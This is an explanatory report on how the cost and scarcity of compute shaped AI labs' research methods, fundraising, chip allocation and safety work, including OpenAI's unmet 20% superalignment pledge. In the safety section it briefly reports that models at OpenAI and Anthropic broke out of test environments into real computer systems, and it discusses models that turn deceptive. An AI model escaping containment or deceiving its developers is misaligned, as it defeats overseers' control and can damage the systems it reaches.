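All these estimates come from a period when labs expected to have more compute every year. If that growth stopped, researchers might turn to methods suited to small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues argue. In support, they ask why researchers don't already know exactly how to build a superintelligence that would need more computing power than they have. One answer is that people have little incentive to look for methods they don't have the compute to use, and couldn't test them anyway.

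This is an argument about induced innovation, the tendency of research to follow scarcity and prices. It explains why people might search for methods that suit small runs, but not whether good ones exist. Companies already have a reason to look because small models are cheap to serve, yet measured progress at small scale has been only about 1.5× a year. A long freeze would still be different because the best-funded labs would put most of their effort into the problem.

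DeepSeek is the closest real example of AI research with restricted compute, because it worked under US export controls on advanced chips. According to Sanderson and colleagues, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. DeepSeek reduced its compute use with a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that uses less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic.

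An elevenfold reduction in chip-hours is good evidence that a lab short of chips can find large savings, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could do without large runs. Assuming the chips ran at a third of their top speed, its final run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3's, and would have taken 2,000 chips two months. Josephson also notes that the most valuable methods DeepSeek used work best at scale. The shortage seems to have led DeepSeek to get more from a large run rather than to make small runs good enough.

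The chip-hours also leave out the research behind the model. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, and the published experiments for those five used a total of 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3's entire training run. The other twelve came from elsewhere, so DeepSeek also benefited from other people's experiments. The H800 was also a capable chip. Denain and Wu point out that it has the same top speed as an H100, but slower memory and connections.

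Barnett expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, while Josephson thinks they will hinder the largest breakthroughs without stopping progress. DeepSeek's success fits both views, since nobody knows what it would have achieved with more chips. Its chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But a lab with a few thousand chips can run many experiments a year at 10^23 FLOP each. Controls that leave a lab that many chips probably restrict its largest training runs and its service to customers more than its search for ideas.

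### AI systems as researchers

By 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of research work, so labs could add research effort without hiring people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If a day of agent work were as productive as a day of human work, research effort would have roughly quadrupled. In the example above, that would raise F to 1.6 with σ at 0.5, or to 2.3 with σ at 2.

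An agent's day is probably worth less than that. OpenAI found that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The results were very uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) also reports that the agents failed 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code.

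Better judgement can save experiment compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. The model used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are the best evidence so far that AI research effort can replace some compute, but eight tasks can't show whether the model would recognise which ideas will work at frontier scale.

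Cunningham and colleagues describe a less encouraging test, published by the evaluation group METR in July 2026, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents were older than Opus 5.5, so newer ones may keep finding improvements for longer.

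Agents also need chips of their own, which a human researcher doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and the November post put the figure at $2,400. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to divide them between running agents and running the experiments those agents propose.

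OpenAI hasn't had to work with a fixed amount of compute. Its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company linked this to its use of agents, but noted that its compute had also grown a lot. It called compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Because agent use and compute grew together, we can't estimate σ from either the record number of experiments per experimenter or the faster fall in pretraining loss that year.

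Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams different amounts of research labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

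## How the cost of compute pushed labs towards products and outside capital

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity with nothing to sell. By late 2026 it expected $35 billion in revenue for the year and was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 to work on AI safety, had just completed a record stock market listing. Many people put this change down to the price of compute. Their explanation has four steps:

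1. Training runs came to cost more than donors would give.
2. The labs therefore took money from investors.
3. Investors expect a return, so the labs had to sell products.
4. Products need chips to run on, so the labs needed even more compute and even more money.

Any of these steps could fail. A lab might find a rich patron, its investors might wait years for a product, or its customers might pay enough to cover the cost of the chips that serve them and some of the research.

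### What donors could pay for

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but far less arrived. In March 2024, after Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued the company, OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Those donations would easily have covered GPT-3's final training run, at $5 million to $12 million. But if final runs made up only a tenth of research compute spending, as they did in 2024, the research compute for GPT-3 would have cost $50 million to $120 million, and the upper figure is close to the total donated. On the same assumption, donations would not have covered the development of GPT-4, which chief executive Sam Altman said cost more than $100 million to train.

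OpenAI's founders expected compute to be expensive before they had to pay for much of it. By OpenAI's account, they began calculating in early 2017 how much compute a human-level AI might need, and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed, telling them in a December 2018 email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. OpenAI chose which emails to publish in 2024, but Musk's court filings later added many more. The two sides disagreed about almost everything else, so their agreement about the money is good evidence for this account.

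According to a Bloomberg headline collected in *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from $30 million in 2017. On those figures, spending grew about 2.3× a year for nine years. The 2017 figure looks high for compute alone, since OpenAI's tax return for that year lists about $8 million for cloud computing, roughly a quarter of its expenses. No donor could cover the 2026 figure. The Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest charities, planned to spend $9 billion that year.

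The cost of compute ruled out charitable funding only for labs that wanted to build the most capable models. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, is still a nonprofit and trains the open OLMo models on a far smaller budget than the frontier labs have.

### Ambition, control and pay

Ambition is therefore part of the cause, and it appears throughout the emails. In January 2018 Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete with Google. He thought a for-profit company might bring in steadier income, but that building a product from scratch would distract from research. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for the research out of its car business. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders with his approval, but they did not adopt the idea.

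By then Musk and the other founders had already fallen out over control. In 2017 they had agreed to set up a for-profit company, but Musk wanted to hold most of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. In an email that September, Brockman and Sutskever objected that these terms could give him absolute control over a very powerful AI. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. So OpenAI ran short of donations partly because its founders were fighting over who would run it.

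Musk's lawyers also used Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. OpenAI says the lawyers took the notes out of context. Even on the least charitable reading, the notes explain why a founder might prefer a for-profit company, but not why that company would need billions of dollars a year.

The cost of talent is a better rival explanation for the early years. OpenAI was bidding against Google for researchers and, as a charity, had no shares to offer them. Its tax return shows it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. When OpenAI announced its new "capped-profit" company in March 2019, it gave hiring as a reason alongside cloud computing and supercomputers. Staff probably cost more than chips then, but this changed as models grew. A February 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts compute at more than half of AI companies'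 expenses.

### Investors who also sold compute

OpenAI's capped-profit company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the charity. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so much of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. Microsoft immediately gained a large cloud customer and the right to sell OpenAI's technology, while an ordinary investor would have had to wait for profits. Such a deal probably made it easier to raise money for compute than for anything else.

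Anthropic was a company from the beginning. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates. The next large investments came from cloud companies. Google committed more than $2 billion in 2023. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found $8 billion of Anthropic notes in Amazon's accounts, bought between 2023 and 2025. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of compute.

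The investor InterCapital lists the terms of three larger deals for Anthropic's compute. Amazon is to supply up to 5 gigawatts of its Trainium chips, and Google and Broadcom are to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs between 2027 and 2031. Anthropic pays SpaceX, the parent company of its direct competitor xAI, $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus data centers until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice. These payments come to $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

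### Whether investment forced the labs to sell products

OpenAI's announcements support the view that the cost of compute pushed it towards products. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. Less than a year later it was selling access to GPT-3, and it described commercial products as one way to secure enough funding. ChatGPT fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI released it in 2022 as a free research preview and was surprised by its success.

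Anthropic waited longer to release a product. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research rather than releasing it. The public version came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. About $700 million from investors funded the company through its two years without a product. By April 2023, Anthropic was raising money to beat its rivals as well as to pay its bills. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained that month, it proposed spending $1 billion over 18 months and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

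Once the products sold well, they paid for much of the compute. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to a calculation from its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If so, it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money since its founding, despite an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Most of the capital therefore served to support future orders for compute, because suppliers and lenders want to see that a customer can pay.

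*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) relays press reports that OpenAI would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In the third quarter, OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's loss of $567 million. Both losses include pay in shares. In 2026, the claim that compute costs force a lab to keep raising outside money fit OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

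### The revenue that the commitments require

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an annual rate, that is about a 90-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grew 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI.

Anthropic has promised to spend much more. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the total for seven contracts in the prospectus at $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in all. Press reports a month earlier, based on a draft, had put the total at $518 billion.

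We can use Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 to estimate how much revenue this would take. Tully reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes share-based pay. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $9 billion. All other costs therefore came to about $5.7 billion, or 35 cents per dollar of revenue. That leaves 65 cents for compute, so Anthropic needs about $1.50 of revenue to cover each dollar it spends on compute.

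| Commitments counted | Total | Revenue needed per year if paid over 5 years | If paid over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part Anthropic can't cancel | $441 billion | $132 billion | $66 billion |
| All seven contracts | $630 billion | $189 billion | $95 billion |
| Mowshowitz's total | $800 billion | $240 billion | $120 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. At that rate, it could just about meet its fixed commitments over ten years, but it would need twice as much revenue to meet them within five. The real schedule is probably closer to five years, since the SpaceX deal ends in 2029 and the Google and Broadcom chips arrive by 2031. This assumes that Anthropic's other costs keep growing in line with revenue. If they grow more slowly, it would need less revenue.

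Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so doubling its sales doesn't look hard. But growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which is still more than fourfold a year, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November listing at $81.3 billion, while Dina puts them at more than $100 billion. Together with the company's cash, the proceeds come to over $200 billion, enough to pay all seven contracts for about a year and a half at the five-year rate, even with no revenue.

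OpenAI's plans depend more on growth that hasn't happened yet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation that put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, with revenue rising from about $36 billion to $350 billion a year. In February OpenAI had told investors around $600 billion, though that may have covered less. If revenue grows at a steady rate, it adds up to about $760 billion over the period. If it first jumps to $105 billion in 2027, as OpenAI now forecasts, the total is closer to $880 billion. Compute alone would use up roughly all of that revenue, which is why the presentation also projects $278 billion of negative cash flow.

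In 2026 OpenAI expected about 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Anthropic earned slightly less than that per dollar in the last quarter of 2025, but $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the gap between the companies comes from accounting. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and Amazon's share as a cost, whereas OpenAI counts only the money it receives. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, before 2026 OpenAI booked 20% of sales made through a partner's cloud and did not pay for the chips used to serve them.

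### Dividing the chips

A lab with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between serving customers, running experiments and training models. Serving customers brings in money immediately. Experiments and training produce returns later, if at all, but without them the lab's models soon fall behind. In principle, the lab should move chips between uses until an extra chip would be worth about the same in each, including any safety research it wants to protect. But managers can only guess how much a chip is worth in experiments, whereas they know how much it earns serving customers.

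In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research and training compute as on inference. That balance can change fast when a product becomes popular. In spring 2025 Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* described xAI moving chips to inference because of demand for its Grok 3 model in India, and Google giving more of its TPUs to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The firm's technology analysts worried that consumer demand would delay future models.

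Labs can't freely reassign all their chips. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, so a lab can't easily do one on spare chips spread across many places. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the labs' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips they use for this would add about a quarter to the compute of OpenAI or Anthropic, but the labs may have no right to use those chips for research.

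A fast-growing lab may eventually be unable to serve everyone even if it stops all research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size grows 3.4×. If a lab used 40% of its chips to serve customers, and its demand and capacity grew at those rates, serving every request a year later would take 118% of the chips it had by then. The lab would have to charge more, turn some requests away or find a way to answer them with less compute.

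### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's two newest types of chip, which make up about 40% of the world's AI compute, could generate 20 billion tokens per second running the open model Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token requests. That fell to 500 million with the 128,000-token requests common in long agent tasks. Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, so the chips had ample capacity for short chats but perhaps not for agents.

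Serving more users at once lowers the cost per user only up to a point. A chip spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, and each reading can serve a whole batch of users. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 chips reaches its maximum output with about 870 users if each sends 8,000 tokens, but with only 130 if each sends 25,000. Adding users beyond that makes everyone wait longer without increasing output.

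At Epoch AI's growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 2.9 a year. Even the lowest estimate of demand would exceed the chips' capacity for long requests within about ten months, and the highest would exceed their capacity for short ones in about 18 months. Epoch AI stresses how uncertain this is. It based the estimates of demand partly on Google's token counts and on how much software engineers at Apple and Meta use AI, and the sizes of the models behind those tokens are unknown. Supply may also grow faster than Epoch AI assumed, since its November data show capacity for agent tasks growing 4.6× in a year.

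The labs had already responded to shortages of compute by restricting access to their products. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan because, Altman said, it had run out of chips. A month later it limited image generation and delayed the feature for free users. That summer Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers after some had run its coding tool around the clock. In 2026 chip rental prices rose, and Epoch AI expected a crunch to make the best models more expensive while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. It thought those users would lose little in absolute terms because small models improve quickly.

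More money did not always bring more compute quickly. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported in September that both labs were looking for 20-to-30-megawatt sites to use while gigawatt projects ran late. In October, TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) described Nvidia racks arriving at Amazon sites that had no electricity for them.

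Then, in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. A shortage of electricity could explain the unsold servers, but not the lower rental rates, since a rented chip already has power. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI startups have more capacity than they can use. These reports cover a few weeks and mostly smaller companies, so they don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic had enough. But they are evidence against the idea that demand would exceed supply everywhere by the end of the year.

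### How the labs borrow

Data centers cost so much that financing them could become the limit on scaling. The Information cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that one gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and argues that capital has replaced compute as the main bottleneck.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, based on one project. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centers. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, and companies other than Anthropic bore most of the risk.

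For the chips, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created for this one deal. The company buys racks of TPUs as they become available, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and must then cover most of what lenders are still owed on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, ranks behind the rest and pays 8.5%.

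The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, lenders charged 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites.

Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and the deal shows that a lab can obtain far more hardware than it could buy itself. But most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom and Google as well as on Anthropic. If demand for AI fell sharply, those two companies would lose sales just as their guarantees came due. The racks would also be worth less, because with price-performance improving 1.35× a year, buyers could get the same computing power after five years for less than a quarter of the original price.

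Borrowing became harder and more expensive that autumn. Investors still had money for AI, but they treated Anthropic and OpenAI very differently. In October 吕 reported that funds linked to the investment firm Blackstone wanted a return of more than 10% on $9 billion of debt for another Anthropic TPU deal. By December OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes its loans expensive.

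### Whether investors have committed too much

The hedge fund founder Ken Griffin said in October 2026 that investors were almost certainly in an AI bubble, though he expected some companies to be long-term winners. The research firm New Constructs calculated that by 2035 Anthropic would need $358 billion a year in after-tax operating profit and $3.6 trillion in revenue to justify the $2 trillion valuation then under discussion. That revenue would exceed the combined revenue of seven of the largest American technology companies.

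The revenue figure assumes a profit margin of only 10%. At 30%, the same profit would require $1.2 trillion in revenue, which is still 18 times Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Investors eventually settled on a lower price, and Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The best argument on the other side is how fast sales have grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion, and that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double their sales in a year. The investor Xie Siyuan told 吕 that profits would appear quickly if the labs stopped scaling. That is plausible for Anthropic, which was close to breaking even while it was still scaling. But a lab that stopped alone would soon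 have an outdated model, and its customers could switch to a competitor. It would also still owe payments on contracts it can't cancel.

A fall in valuations would probably hurt OpenAI sooner than Anthropic, because OpenAI needs to raise new money every year. Both would then have to earn revenue quickly from the chips they had already ordered, which could leave less computing power for long experiments.

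### Labs that took another route

Google already had an advertising business that paid for its research and its own chips, so it could build frontier models without selling a stake to a cloud company. It still has to divide its chips, and says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that even Google planned to raise $80 billion in outside capital for its AI buildout. A rich parent company can therefore delay raising outside capital, but perhaps not indefinitely if spending keeps growing this fast.

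Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without a product. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that the company would focus on research and work out later how to make money. Its investors have accepted this, so taking investment doesn't always force a lab to sell something soon. But $3 billion would cover only about three weeks of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending. That may be enough if Sutskever is right that new ideas now matter more than scale. Otherwise, the company will have to raise much more, and later investors may be less patient.

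DeepSeek is the strongest counterexample. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US restricted their export. DeepSeek had no outside venture capital when it released its V3 and R1 models, which it gave away, and it didn't need income from customers to keep going. So in early 2025 a single patron could still support a lab close to the frontier, at least one that used its chips very efficiently. But the free models and cheap service attracted users very quickly. In February 2025, a few weeks after releasing R1, DeepSeek stopped letting customers add credit to their accounts because it didn't have enough servers.

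## How compute shaped safety work inside the labs

Safety researchers at the labs try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, which the field calls alignment, and to keep people from misusing them. Much of this work requires compute. Researchers train models with deliberate flaws to find out whether their tests catch them, and monitoring systems use one model to check another. Labs draw this compute from the same budget they use to build new models and serve customers. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also cited compute when they argued that people who worry about AI should build frontier models themselves.

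### Safety research on frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for training large models. Some of the most dangerous behaviour may appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers can't study it in small ones. Several safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a weak model does this badly. Anthropic concluded that safety research needed a lab that could work with frontier models, which in practice meant raising the money to train them.

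Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *The Checklist* that failing to find enough compute or botching a major pretraining run could damage Anthropic's safety work. Altman had made a similar case in February 2023, when he wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, but proposed no way to measure either.

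Some research did need a frontier model. In December 2023 OpenAI's researchers tested whether a weak model could supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The supervisor was about the size of GPT-2 and the student was GPT-4, so only a lab with something like GPT-4 could run the experiment. Fortune (2026) reported that in summer 2026 models at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and got into real computer systems. Researchers with only small models could hardly have discovered this behavior.

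But researchers can use frontier models without founding a company to build them. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives outside safety researchers free time on 80 Nvidia A100 chips, because many can't afford to run large models. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need a year to repeat GPT-3's training run, so researchers can use them to study open models but not to train anything near the frontier. Labs can also give outsiders access. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, that it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have. If labs had offered this in 2021, the case for founding another one would have been weaker, but they didn't, and outsiders couldn't have forced them to.

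Critics reply that a lab founded for safety is still another competitor in a race. A month after it published *Core views*, Anthropic was raising money to beat its rivals. Fortune (September 2026) quoted a researcher who said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Each lab can use that fear to justify continuing to build, which in turn gives the other labs reason to be afraid.

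Nobody can say how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic. Google and OpenAI were already in it, and Anthropic chose not to release its first Claude in 2022. Whether building frontier models to study safety was worth speeding up the race also depends on how hard alignment is. If dangerous behaviour shows up early and responds to ordinary fixes, a lab with frontier models can find and correct it. If models become deceptive suddenly, or hide it well, the lab will have sped up the race and learned too little to justify doing so.

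### Starting early to avoid an overhang

In his post, Altman also argued that the safest outcome was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He thought slow improvement was more likely if AGI arrived early because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning existing chips that could support much larger training runs but aren't yet used for them.

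If training the first AGI takes nearly all the chips a lab can get, the lab can scale it up only as fast as new chips arrive, and researchers have time to study each version. If everyone instead waited ten years while price-performance kept improving 1.35× a year, the same money would buy 20 times as much compute, so a lab that found the right method could scale it up twentyfold almost at once.

The argument works only if chips keep improving whether or not anyone builds AI, and if labs that start early really use up the spare chips. Lack of compute must also be what is holding back AGI. If the obstacle is a missing idea, someone could have that idea at any time, when plenty of chips are already available. And the months gained after AGI must be more useful to safety researchers than the years lost before it, which is a matter of judgement.

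Altman's argument is weakest on the growth of the chip supply. If sales of AI computing power kept growing at the recent 2.5× a year, they would grow 98-fold in five years, compared with 4.5-fold from better price-performance alone. Manufacturers expanded because AI companies were buying, and the same demand probably made chips improve faster. Starting early therefore creates much of the compute that Altman assumes would come anyway.

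The labs have not used up the spare chips either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so it could in principle have grown ninefold without any new chips being made. Other owners would not have given theirs up quickly, but a company with a far better model could have outbid many of them. The chips used to train a model can also run it afterwards, and in the time the training took they could generate up to three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. Even a lab with no spare chips could therefore run a great many copies of its first AGI.

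Commenters on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the argument, raised another problem with it. One pointed out that labs in 2023 still had room to use far more compute, so an AGI built very soon would arrive with a large overhang. Another thought Altman was comparing an early AGI with one built after a ten-year halt in research, by which time AGI might run on a small cluster. On that reading the argument is reasonable, but it only counts against a long halt that doesn't also restrict the chip industry, and it gives little reason to prefer a fast pace to a somewhat slower one.

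A year later Altman seemed to be working against his own argument. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely doubted that Altman would get the money, but noted that 1% of it would have nearly doubled the world's yearly spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely argued that making compute cheaper speeds up AI without anyone understanding it better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute then grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. This was a 17-fold rise in two years, while better price-performance alone would have given less than a twofold rise.

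Altman's position is consistent if an overhang means the gap between the chips that exist and the chips in use, since a lab that uses every new chip at once doesn't widen that gap. But the argument then loses its main attraction, because progress would be as fast as the world can build data centers. OpenAI had also delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid speeding up the race, which is odd if sooner is safer. It is hard to find a decision that the overhang argument changed, and OpenAI needed more chips for its research and customers in any case.

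### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Sutskever and OpenAI's head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

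The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the amount did not grow with the company. OpenAI gave no schedule. It called the new team its main bet but expected "many teams to contribute", so it was unclear whether all of the compute was for that team, though most people assumed it was.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the size. A fifth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023 was about 20,600 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat GPT-3's training run in eleven hours. OpenAI had fewer chips in July of that year, though it may have counted some it had ordered but not yet received. If it had permanently set aside 20,600 H100-equivalents, they would have been 5% of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% a year later. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, they would have cost $270 million to $540 million a year, or 5–11% of what OpenAI spent on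 R&D compute in 2024.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to 20%, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI allocated its compute every quarter and gave the team far less than it had promised. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between these allocations, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. One person said nobody had explained whether 20% meant a fifth each year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it in the last year. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike also wrote, when he resigned in May 2024, that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, less than a year after announcing it.

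Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, defended the reorganisation. OpenAI had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation, where they would work alongside the people building the models. Altman and Brockman likewise wanted safety work to concentrate on testing models under development. This is a fair argument about where safety researchers should work, but it doesn't explain why they were short of chips while the team existed. People also kept leaving after the move. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had identified eight more departures, including that of OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

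The requests met resistance because chips were scarce, and a product or another research group wanted every chip the team received. But scarcity does not explain why this team kept losing. OpenAI could have met the full pledge, and its compute nearly quadrupled in the year it closed the team. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence once Altman returned. A sixth said the trouble had begun earlier. Whenever it began, someone at OpenAI was choosing how to divide the compute, and after November the team had no one senior enough to argue for it.

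### How much compute safety gets

The clearest public figure comes from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the company used about 6% of its AI R&D compute for safety work from 13 to 20 July 2026, half the 12% used for research led by AI systems. The R&D total excludes compute for serving customers. If Anthropic splits its compute evenly between R&D and serving customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, safety work uses about 3% of the company's compute.

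A small share can still be a lot of compute. Adding Colossus 1 to Anthropic's total for the end of 2025 gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and 3% of that is 45,000, more than twice OpenAI's entire pledge. The 45,000 figure is a guess based on another company's split, and the 6% covers only one week. Anthropic has given no comparable share for earlier years, so outsiders can't tell whether it is rising. No such figure is public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

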